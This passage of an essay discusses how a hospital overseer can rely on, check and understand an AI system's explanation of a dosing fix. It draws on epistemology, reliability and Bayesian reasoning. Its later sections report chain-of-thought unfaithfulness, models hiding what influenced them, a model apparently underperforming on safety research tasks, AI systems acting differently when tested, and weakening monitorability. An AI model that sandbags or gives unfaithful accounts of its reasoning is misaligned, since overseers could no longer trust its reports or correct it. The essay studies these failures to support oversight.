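Extended understanding also conflicts with the purpose of oversight. Clark's condition of automatic endorsement requires that a person not usually scrutinize the information, but scrutiny is the overseer's job. The more she treats the AI system as Otto treats his notebook, the stronger the case that it is part of her mind, and the less she is overseeing it. Otto also has reason to trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, whereas the overseer did not write the AI system's output.

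Pritchard points out that the condition allows for some scrutiny, since people occasionally doubt their own memories. The overseer could perhaps accept routine output automatically and examine only unusual cases, but a change to a program that sets patients' doses is a case she should examine. She could also extend her mind with a different tool, such as a simple dose calculator that she has used for years and others have tested, and use it to check the AI system's work. This avoids the conflict, but only because the system she is overseeing is no longer part of her mind.

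### Whether the AI system understands anything itself

Much of this would matter less if the AI system understood the overdoses on its own. Whether it does depends partly on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues show this with two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76% right.

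Chen and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding consists of what a system can do. LOOK-UP has the better score, but it fails for times that aren't in its table, while EQUATION can still give an answer. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists of what is inside the system, and only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Either account can also include requirements about a system's history, such as a causal connection to the things it is supposed to understand, or about subjective experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these views, but they want people who make claims about machine understanding to say which one they mean.

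The difference matters in practice to an overseer, who normally sees only what the system can do. On a model-based account, the system's good answers are merely evidence of understanding, and they can mislead. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted them well even though its internal map contained impossible streets.

DuVall argues that language models do not understand on any of three accounts of understanding, including Hills's list of abilities, because they only predict likely words from what they have absorbed. DuVall compares them to the chauffeur in a probably invented story about the physicist Max Planck. The chauffeur has heard Planck's lecture so often that he can deliver it perfectly. When someone asks a difficult question, he says it is so easy that his chauffeur can answer it, and points to Planck in the front row. DuVall thinks a language model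 is like this chauffeur, but with billions of lectures and answers memorised.

The story shows that reciting an explanation isn't the same as understanding it, but the comparison no longer fits the most capable systems. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October 2026. An internal model produced them, many with proofs that a computer can check. The model can't have memorised proofs that nobody had written. It may still lack understanding on a model-based account, or on one that requires experience, but we can no longer argue that it lacks understanding because it merely repeats what it has heard.

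Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, gives a different reason for denying that AI systems understand. Pragmatic understanding is, roughly, knowing one's way around something well enough to achieve one's goals with it. Stuart thinks it requires skills, not just abilities. Anyone with good eyesight has the ability to see an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned to find tumours in one, through deliberate effort that deserves praise. To have a skill in this sense, one must be responsible for having it, which requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. Stuart argues that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has neither, since it isn't aware of what a protein is. If grasping an explanation is also a skill, as Stuart suggests, AI systems will often fail to understand why things are so.

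Like most philosophers of AI, Stuart assumes without argument that current systems can't be responsible for what they do. The argument also makes praise central to understanding, but attributability might be enough, as it might be for credit. Stuart objects that telescopes and calculators would then have achievements too. But a calculator can't explain its result or say what would follow if the facts were different, so requiring a wider range of abilities might exclude it just as effectively as requiring responsibility.

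Stuart thinks that AI can increase the pragmatic understanding of people who use it. Scientists gain new skills by learning to work with AlphaFold, and a laboratory that uses it has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. The program contributes its abilities, and the people contribute skill and responsibility. At least some members must have the relevant skills, and programs alone could not supply the responsibility, however many there were.

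This is probably the most promising version of a human–AI unit, but it describes skill at getting something done. The hospital's staff could become very good at getting an AI system to make correct repairs, even if none of them could tell the board why the patients had received too much.

### Why the understanding may have to be human

Heidari and Mohseni argue that a community needs people who can do this, even if AI systems become better than people at research. They think one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding. By this they mean that people share an ability to explain, predict and contest claims about the world, and pass it on to new members. Like Boyd, they allow this understanding to be spread across people who each grasp only part of it. But group understanding would be empty if no member had to grasp anything, so they require human members to do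 the grasping.

It may seem arbitrary to exclude AI systems from a community if they can generate, explain and criticise scientific claims. Heidari and Mohseni don't insist on excluding them. They say that communities decide whom to admit and have changed their minds before. They note that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and can't be sanctioned as a colleague could be. Their main reply, which would hold even if this changed, is that understanding helps a society to contest claims about the world it acts on, and can do so only if people have it. If an AI system understood the world and no human did, people could control things that they were unable to question.

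AI understanding can't, by definition, achieve an aim that specifies human understanding, so the argument depends on the reasons for having that aim. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is valuable in itself, that it allows a community to notice and correct failures, and that people can't govern themselves if they can't contest the claims they act on. Correcting failures is the most relevant reason for an overseer, because a check on an AI system is of little use if it relies entirely on the same system. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and had acceptable aims, but they think the other two would be just as strong.

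None of this rules out that an overseer and an AI system can understand something together. Heidari and Mohseni could accept that they do and still say the hospital lacks something it needs, because nobody there can question the system's part of the explanation.

They also answer four other objections. One is that insisting on human understanding could delay cures and so lead to deaths. They reply that doctors may use a treatment that works before anyone knows why it works, as they did with general anaesthesia and still do with lithium. In extreme emergencies, they would even let the research go ahead without the work of understanding. They admit that money spent on explaining old results can't pay for new ones.

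Another objection is that scientists have always depended on other people's understanding. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands and can be questioned, contested and held to account. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since anyone can question an AI system for as long as they like. But they may not have a person who can tell whether its answers are good, or a system that can be held to account for them.

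Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI system that knows human values perfectly. They compare letting it choose what to research to replacing an election with an accurate prediction of the winner, which would lack the authority that comes from people deliberating and voting. This supports the earlier point about the overseer's goals. Even if the AI system could predict that the hospital would prefer a delay to an overdose, the hospital would still have to decide.

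The remaining objection is that scientists give up understanding all the time, as when they let software do their statistics. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, while an AI system can take over a task without any human understanding it. AI can also take over the checks that would otherwise let people notice errors. Heidari and Mohseni are right to say "usually", since the hospital ran a program for years that filled in normal kidney values, and quite possibly nobody on its staff knew this.

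In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) define collective understanding as a capacity. People have it if their understanding is complementary, if they can find and combine the expertise they need and examine their disagreements, and if they can keep doing this as the evidence and the group's membership change. No individual has to understand everything. Organisations could use this definition without settling any of the disputes above, because it leaves open whether AI systems understand and doesn't assume that organisations have minds. Unlike Boyd, Zhu and colleagues don't require mutual reliance, and they don't require agreement either, so Boyd's two historians of Rome might qualify if they could discuss their disagreement productively.

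On this definition, a stored answer is only a resource until people can connect it to what they are able to do. Zhu and colleagues propose ways of designing AI systems to help people make this connection, including one for spreading expertise across people and testing whether they can pass it on. They illustrate their proposals with hypothetical cases, so how well the designs work is not yet known.

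The hospital could apply the definition the next time its programmer goes on holiday. It still has the capacity if the kidney specialist can use the AI system's explanation to answer a new question from the board and can say what evidence would show that the explanation is wrong. If she can only forward the question to the system, the hospital has only the resource.

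## When an overseer may rely on an explanation without following it

Patients need antibiotics tonight, even if no one at the hospital can question the AI system's explanation. The head of medication safety may therefore have to rely on the system, that is, act on its result because of where it came from, without establishing it herself. People often rely on human experts this way, and *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that doing so can be more rational than thinking for oneself.

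### Deferring to experts

Hardwig starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. He thinks such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for hers. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that she has done the necessary research, and they can be good even if the layperson could not do that research, judge its merits or understand it.

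The alternative is Kant's advice to think for oneself, which Hardwig calls a romantic ideal. Someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson may raise objections but lets the expert decide whether they are any good, because only people with the expert's training can tell. A layperson who asks a second expert to assess the first then depends on the second expert too.

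Scientists depend on each other in much the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig argues that if anyone knows what the paper reports, then either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the whole team.

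Some of this applies poorly to AI systems. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If the AI system found its fix by trying one edit after another, the chain may end in a log that nobody has read. An overseer also can't let the system decide whether her objections to it are good, but she can take them to a pharmacist or a programmer.

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they suspect that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. The same should be true of AI systems. A programmer who can read the new code needs to worry less about the system's biases than an overseer who can't.

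### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) complains that Hardwig makes the layperson's trust sound blind. Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. An overseer often consults only one AI system, but she can use the same kinds of evidence to decide whether to accept its claims.

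A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Answering every objection is weak evidence when the expert is a language model, because the model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, good or bad. Setting two AI systems to argue against each other might make their arguments more informative. The overseer can also check some of the explanation's statements herself. For example, if the explanation includes the claim that results from the night shift came back late, she can check it against the laboratory's records.

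A second opinion is weaker evidence than it seems if it isn't independent of the first. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, yet their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The weight of a second person's agreement depends on how likely they are to agree when the first person is right, divided by how likely they are to agree when the first person is wrong. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1, and a novice who has already heard the guru should not change her mind at all when the follower agrees. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees 80% of the time in either case.

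Agreement from a second copy of an AI system adds little evidence. Separate runs can differ, so asking again may expose a random slip, but if the model has learned something false about kidneys, its copies will have the same false belief. A system from another company may be a better check, though Goldman points out that experts in one field often share a source even when neither has influenced the other, and two AI systems may have learned from much of the same text. Agreement from the pharmacists who work out doses by hand is stronger evidence because they use a different method.

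**Credentials.** A degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents are test scores and a regulator's approval. These are weaker evidence of competence than a pharmacist's degree, because almost anyone who can pass a pharmacology exam can also do many things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a prescription is for the wrong patient, while an AI system that passes may not be able to. Its developer may also replace the model without changing the product's name, so that the old scores are for a system the hospital no longer uses.

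**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An overseer has the same reason to be careful with a developer's evaluation of its own product. It is harder to tell whether the system itself has something like interests, and the answer affects how far she can trust even a good record.

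Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, but a novice who can't tell which answers are right seems unable to tell who has been right before. Goldman answers that a question only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. Few people in 2001 could have said whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. In the same way, the overseer doesn't need to understand a fix to see whether patients' blood levels of the antibiotic return to the safe range.

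Track records are easier to collect for AI systems than for people, because the hospital can test a system on thousands of old cases in an afternoon. But a system that makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And if only a handful of the 300 patients had both failing kidneys and a late test result, the record is very weak evidence of how the system handles such patients, who are the ones the old program harmed.

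### Replacing her own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the AI system has a good record and reports that typing errors played no part in the overdoses, but the overseer doubts this because she knows that nurses on one ward often mistype figures. It isn't obvious what she should do about her doubt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Linda Zagzebski's view that an authority's word on a claim p "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them". Grundmann goes further in a passage quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), saying that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop using our own reasoning on the question as evidence either way. Jennifer Lackey objects that a man would then be justified in believing his otherwise reliable pastor's claim that women are inherently inferior to men. She thinks an authority's word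 is a very strong reason that we should weigh with all our others.

The case for replacement is stronger than this example suggests. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed change is safe. The AI system answers 95 correctly, and the overseer, working alone, answers 80 correctly. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 23 questions, and the system will be right on 19 of those. If the overseer had to pick an answer each time with nothing else to go on, she would do best to always pick the system's.

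But besides picking an answer, an overseer can hold a change back and ask someone to look at it. If she sends the 23 disagreements to the pharmacists, they will see four of the system's five errors. If she lets the system's word replace her own reasons, she won't know which changes to send. Like one of the guru's followers, she would also sign whether the system was right or wrong, so the hospital would learn nothing from her signature.

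So weighing suits an overseer whose task is to catch errors, even if replacement suits a patient who only wants the most likely answer. The calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the system's, which may not be true if she reads a persuasive explanation before making up her mind. Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to form their own interpretation of a result before asking an AI system for one, because seeing the system's interpretation first anchors theirs. An overseer could likewise write down what she expects before reading the explanation.

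### Whether reliability is enough

If an overseer can't follow a system's reasoning, her main reason for relying on it will be that it is usually right. Some philosophers think this is all she needs. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend such a view for computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for any human to inspect. On this view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

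They describe four ways of showing that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly computes the model it is meant to compute. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they all give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that don't.
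- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

Reliabilists usually say that a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone has shown that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who uses one of these methods to have reasons to think that the method itself is reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

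Something like this extra requirement should apply to overseers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver who hears from Rebecca that one motorway is jammed and from Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the driver can't know that. It would be strange to say that the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Likewise, if a hospital picks one of two untested AI systems and happens to get the reliable one, its overseer has no better grounds for approving changes than if the hospital had picked the unreliable one.

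*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) extends the argument to modern AI. It responds to *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023), which describes a widely held view that scientists who depend on each other need trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Opaque AI systems are a problem for that view because nobody fully understands what they have learned in training. Ortmann replies that scientists can rely on the protein-folding program AlphaFold2 without trusting it, as long as researchers have compellingly shown that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. Scientists still need to trust the researchers who evaluated the program, and those researchers have to be trustworthy.

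Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding. They are right, but this doesn't settle what the overseer should do, because she can approve a safe change without understanding it. Robertson (2025) discusses a related dispute in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Baron thinks a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting an AI system that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules out trust. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

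Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, thinks a good accuracy score has to come with other signs that a system is reliable, such as a connection to accepted science and a community that has tested and debated the results. He describes a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By their measure it was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán nonetheless denies that anyone would be justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of the distance between his eyes.

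A strict reliabilist could object that a system that really is right 95% of the time is reliable, whatever scientists think of it. But Wu and Zhang measured their system's accuracy only on their own photographs, and Durán doubts it would do as well on a larger, more varied collection. His other signs are perhaps most useful as evidence of whether a system will be as accurate on other data.

A system's record in one setting often doesn't carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. The local doctors may have been wrong, or may have followed different guidelines. Either way, a Danish hospital couldn't rely on the American record. The hospital with the dosing program has the same problem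 on a smaller scale. It can learn little from its two years of old prescriptions about how the program will perform in a children's ward that opens next month, or with a new laboratory machine that reports results in different units.

Overseers also have a reason to doubt AI systems that doesn't apply to ordinary instruments. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI system can be more accurate than people without pursuing people's ends. Unlike a thermometer, an AI system might be able to detect that someone is testing it. If it also had aims of its own, it could do well on the tests and behave differently afterwards, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Another copy of the system would be a poor check, since it might share the aims as well as the errors.

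### Testifier or instrument

What the overseer should check depends partly on whether the AI system is more like a witness giving testimony or a thermometer giving a reading. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) says present AI systems probably lack the intentions that most definitions of testimony require.

Even if the system is a testifier, the overseer should look for positive reasons to think that it is reliable, as reductionists require. Non-reductionists are less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless she has a reason to doubt it. One argument for this, which goes back to Thomas Reid, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. That argument doesn't cover AI systems, whose output depends on how their developers trained them. Another view is that a speaker justifies a hearer's belief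 by deliberately assuring her that something is true, which a system without intentions can't do.

Even if the system is an instrument, she needs those reasons. She would want to know how accurate it is, over what range, and whether anyone has altered it since the last calibration. These questions are not enough for language models, which, unlike thermometers, can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear. Bell lists this among the features that affect when people may rely on them. An overseer who asks, "It was the late results, wasn't it?" may get a yes that she wouldn't have got from a neutral question.

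Duede argues that neither category fits, and that scientists' entitlement to rely on deep learning rests on principles that are new to philosophy. Bell suggests, more practically, treating AI systems *as if* they were testifiers when this helps to answer a question, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. That works well for oversight if the overseer uses the comparison only to decide what to ask. She should ask about motives and sincerity, as she would with a witness, but without the presumption of honesty that a witness might get. She should also ask everything she would ask about an instrument such as a thermometer.

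### How much a convincing explanation should add

Suppose the overseer finds an explanation convincing but can't check it. Whether this should make her more confident in the system's answer depends on how often its wrong answers also come with convincing explanations.

Let *r* be the probability that the system is right, judging by its record on similar cases. Let *a* be the proportion of its right answers that come with an explanation she finds convincing, and *b* the same proportion for its wrong answers. Bayes' theorem then gives:

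P(right given convincing) = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

A system that is right 90% of the time gives 900 right answers in 1,000. If *a* is 0.95, 855 of those come with explanations that convince her. If *b* is 0.60, so do 60 of the 100 wrong answers. The system is then right in 855 of the 915 cases where the explanation convinces her, or about 93%. The table shows the results for different values of *b*, including when an explanation fails to convince her.

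| Wrong answers with convincing explanations (*b*) | Chance the system is right if she is convinced | Chance the system is right if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | slightly under 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a convincing explanation adds only three percentage points, while an unconvincing one takes away 37. Such an explanation is more useful for spotting wrong answers than for confirming right ones. In the second row, the explanation makes no difference, however convincing it is. In the third, a convincing explanation makes the answer very slightly less likely to be right. This could happen if the true causes of a problem were usually messy and the system's wrong answers came with tidier explanations.

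The formula uses the same kind of ratio as Goldman's argument about the guru. To raise her confidence from 90% to 99%, *a* would have to be eleven times *b*, so at most about 9% of wrong answers could come with convincing explanations. An independent check can raise her confidence more easily. If the pharmacists' own calculations agree with 95% of the system's right answers and only 10% of its wrong ones, their agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 90% to almost 99%.

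Both *a* and *b* depend on the reader as well as the system. A pharmacist will probably see through more false explanations than a member of the hospital's board, so her *b* will be lower and her being convinced will be stronger evidence. Training may also push both figures towards 1 if the developer rewards the system for explanations that people like, which would make the explanations less informative. Whether an explanation correctly reports how the system reached its answer is a separate question.

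Even a 93% chance that a change is good may not be enough to justify approving it. If approving a bad change would be 50 times as harmful as delaying a good one for a day, the overseer should approve only when that chance exceeds 50 in 51, or about 98%. A convincing explanation with *b* at 0.60 doesn't raise the chance that high, but the pharmacists' agreement does.

### Conditions of reliance

An overseer could meet all the conditions below without following the system's explanation. How strictly she should apply them depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

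1. *The system has been right on tasks of this kind.* The hospital runs it on old cases whose correct answers are known, with enough late results and failing kidneys among them to reveal a fault.
2. *The new case is like the tested ones.* Staff list what has changed since the test, such as the patients, the laboratory's equipment or the version of the model, and test again on anything new.
3. *The system behaves the same way when nobody seems to be testing it.* The hospital slips cases with known answers into ordinary work and compares the error rate with the one from the official test. This is only as good as the disguise.
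4. *Its answer doesn't depend on what the overseer hopes to hear.* She asks about the cause of the overdoses in separate sessions, once hinting at late results and once at typing errors, and sees whether the answer changes.
5. *A second source would catch its mistakes.* The hospital collects answers that it knows to be wrong and counts how many of them the second source accepts. If a second AI system accepts nearly all of them, its agreement is worth little.
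6. *Explanations convince the overseer more often when the answer is right.* She reads a mixture of right and wrong answers with their explanations, without knowing which is which, and the hospital works out *a* and *b* from her verdicts. The wrong answers should be the system's own, because errors that someone has planted may be easier to spot.
7. *She can still say no.* She records her own view first, and somebody other than the system judges her objections. If she has never rejected anything, the hospital should find out whether this is because nothing was wrong.
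8. *Someone trustworthy did the testing and answers for it.* The overseer finds out who they were, who paid them, and whether another team got the same results.
9. *People would notice a failure in time to undo it.* Durán's example of what can go wrong is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from causing a catastrophe. Before the new dosing program goes live, the hospital could feed it a deliberately absurd dose on a dummy patient and time how long it takes for somebody to stop it.

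## Whether the explanation reports how the AI system reached its answer

A correct explanation of the overdoses might not describe how the AI system reached its answer. The system may have tried one edit after another until something worked. In that case the explanation would not be faithful, meaning that it would not correctly report what produced the answer. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the overdoses, if the system misread the code and the explanation sets out that misreading step by step.

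### When faithfulness matters

The head of medication safety can often ignore whether the explanation reports how the AI system reached its answer. A programmer can show her the line of code that fills in a normal value, the laboratory's records show which results came back late, and pharmacists can work out the correct doses. These checks would support the explanation equally well if it had come from another source.

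They don't help with claims about the system's own work. Suppose she reads in the explanation that the system examined every line of code that handles test results and found only one fault. If the system actually stopped at the first edit that passed the hospital's tests, the program may contain a second fault, and she would be approving it based on a search that never happened.

Sometimes people also have a right to know the real basis of a decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that their income was too low. If the decision was based on something else, the applicant hasn't received the explanation they had a right to, even if their income really was low.

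An overseer's trust may also depend on the system's motives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report on one of its own models. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and scored the results against a hidden marking scheme. The model completed about 16% of the items when the instructions presented the work as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when they presented it as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Mowshowitz also quotes Marcus Williams, who sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. An overseer who checked one piece of this work could see that it was poor, but not that the system could have done better.

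### Planting a hint

Many language models now generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is tempting to treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't easily compare it with the model's internal process, so they usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. The commonest test supplies one cause of the answer on purpose:

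1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to C. Only the hint has changed, so the hint presumably made the difference.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

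Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but Young reports that their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, many chains of thought instead contained a false argument for the wrong answer.

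These rates determine how much an overseer can learn from a chain of thought that mentions no outside influence. Suppose a stray hint decides one answer in five, and chains of thought never mention hints that had no effect. If they mention 25% of the hints that decided an answer, finding no mention lowers the chance of a hidden influence only from 20% to about 16%. If they mention 90%, the chance falls to about 2%.

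Some newer models come close to 90%. Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone, had an average rate of 53.9%, so an overseer who mentions her own theory when she asks a question has reason to worry.

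The overseer may also be reading the wrong text, because the explanation she sees is usually part of the final answer and may omit something that the chain of thought contains. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but the answers may mention the hint less often simply because they are shorter and leave out a great deal.

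The exact figures depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three automated classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. In the hospital, the overseer's remark about late results might lead the system to check the laboratory's records first and find a real connection there. A chain of thought that described this connection would report much of what led to the answer, even if it left out her remark.

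*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) usefully distinguishes asking why a model gave an answer from asking what steps it took. The chain of thought in this example shows her something about the steps. But to find out whether the system would have blamed late results without her prompting, she needs the part it left out.

Explanations can be unfaithful even when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tests whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. An overseer could ask in one session whether late results caused more overdoses than typing errors did, and in another whether typing errors caused more than late results. If the system answered "yes" both times, each time with a sensible argument, that would show that at least one of the arguments didn't determine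 its answer. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

### Answers without written steps

A chain of thought can show only the reasoning written in it, and models can do more and more without one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make written reasoning less revealing. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, which improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training and with some changes to their architecture. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text generated by other models.

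The company concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies for what it wants to measure. Inc. Russia adds that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that the researchers warn against treating a model's control over its chain of thought as proof of deceit. Based on tests of models before their release, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

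This trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less revealing, for instance because of training to shorten them. But a chain of thought can predict an answer well without reporting its cause. A fluent argument for option C is a strong sign that the model will answer C, even if it chose C because of a hint.

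Chains of thought can still be useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading them can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only what a model does. But an overseer learns much more from finding a troubling step in a chain of thought than from finding none.

### Evidence from a model's internals

Interpretability research offers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between taking in words and producing them. Any hint that influenced an answer must have done so through these numbers, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it. But people can't read activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools for analysing them taught researchers a great deal, but produced complex output that also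 needed interpreting.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two language models to interpret the activations of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and describes it in English. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from this description alone. The description scores higher when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals.

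*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which follows the same recipe, scores a description by the average squared error with a minus sign in front. If the activation has *n* numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and the reconstructor produces *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then

score = −[(*h*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*h*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²] / *n*

Suppose an activation has just three numbers, (2, 0, −1). From one description, the reconstructor produces (1.8, 0.1, −0.9), which scores −0.02. From another, it produces (0, 1, 0), which scores −2. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions like the first, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions become more informative during training, although the score rewards only accurate reconstruction.

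This formula does not measure whether a description is true. A description scores well if another AI model can use it to recover the numbers, and that model may respond to features of the text that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses this danger. It also reports that both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without them. The overseer would therefore be relying on a description written by one AI system and scored by a second, after both had been trained on summaries written by a third.

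Early results suggest that descriptions can score highly without being good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show mainly that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. A fingerprint, similarly, identifies a person reliably but reveals little about them. The paper also cites Anurin's finding that publicly released versions of the method mostly summarise the model's input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it.

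A verbaliser might even infer the nearby text and restate it, while reporting little about what the model does with that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to such methods.

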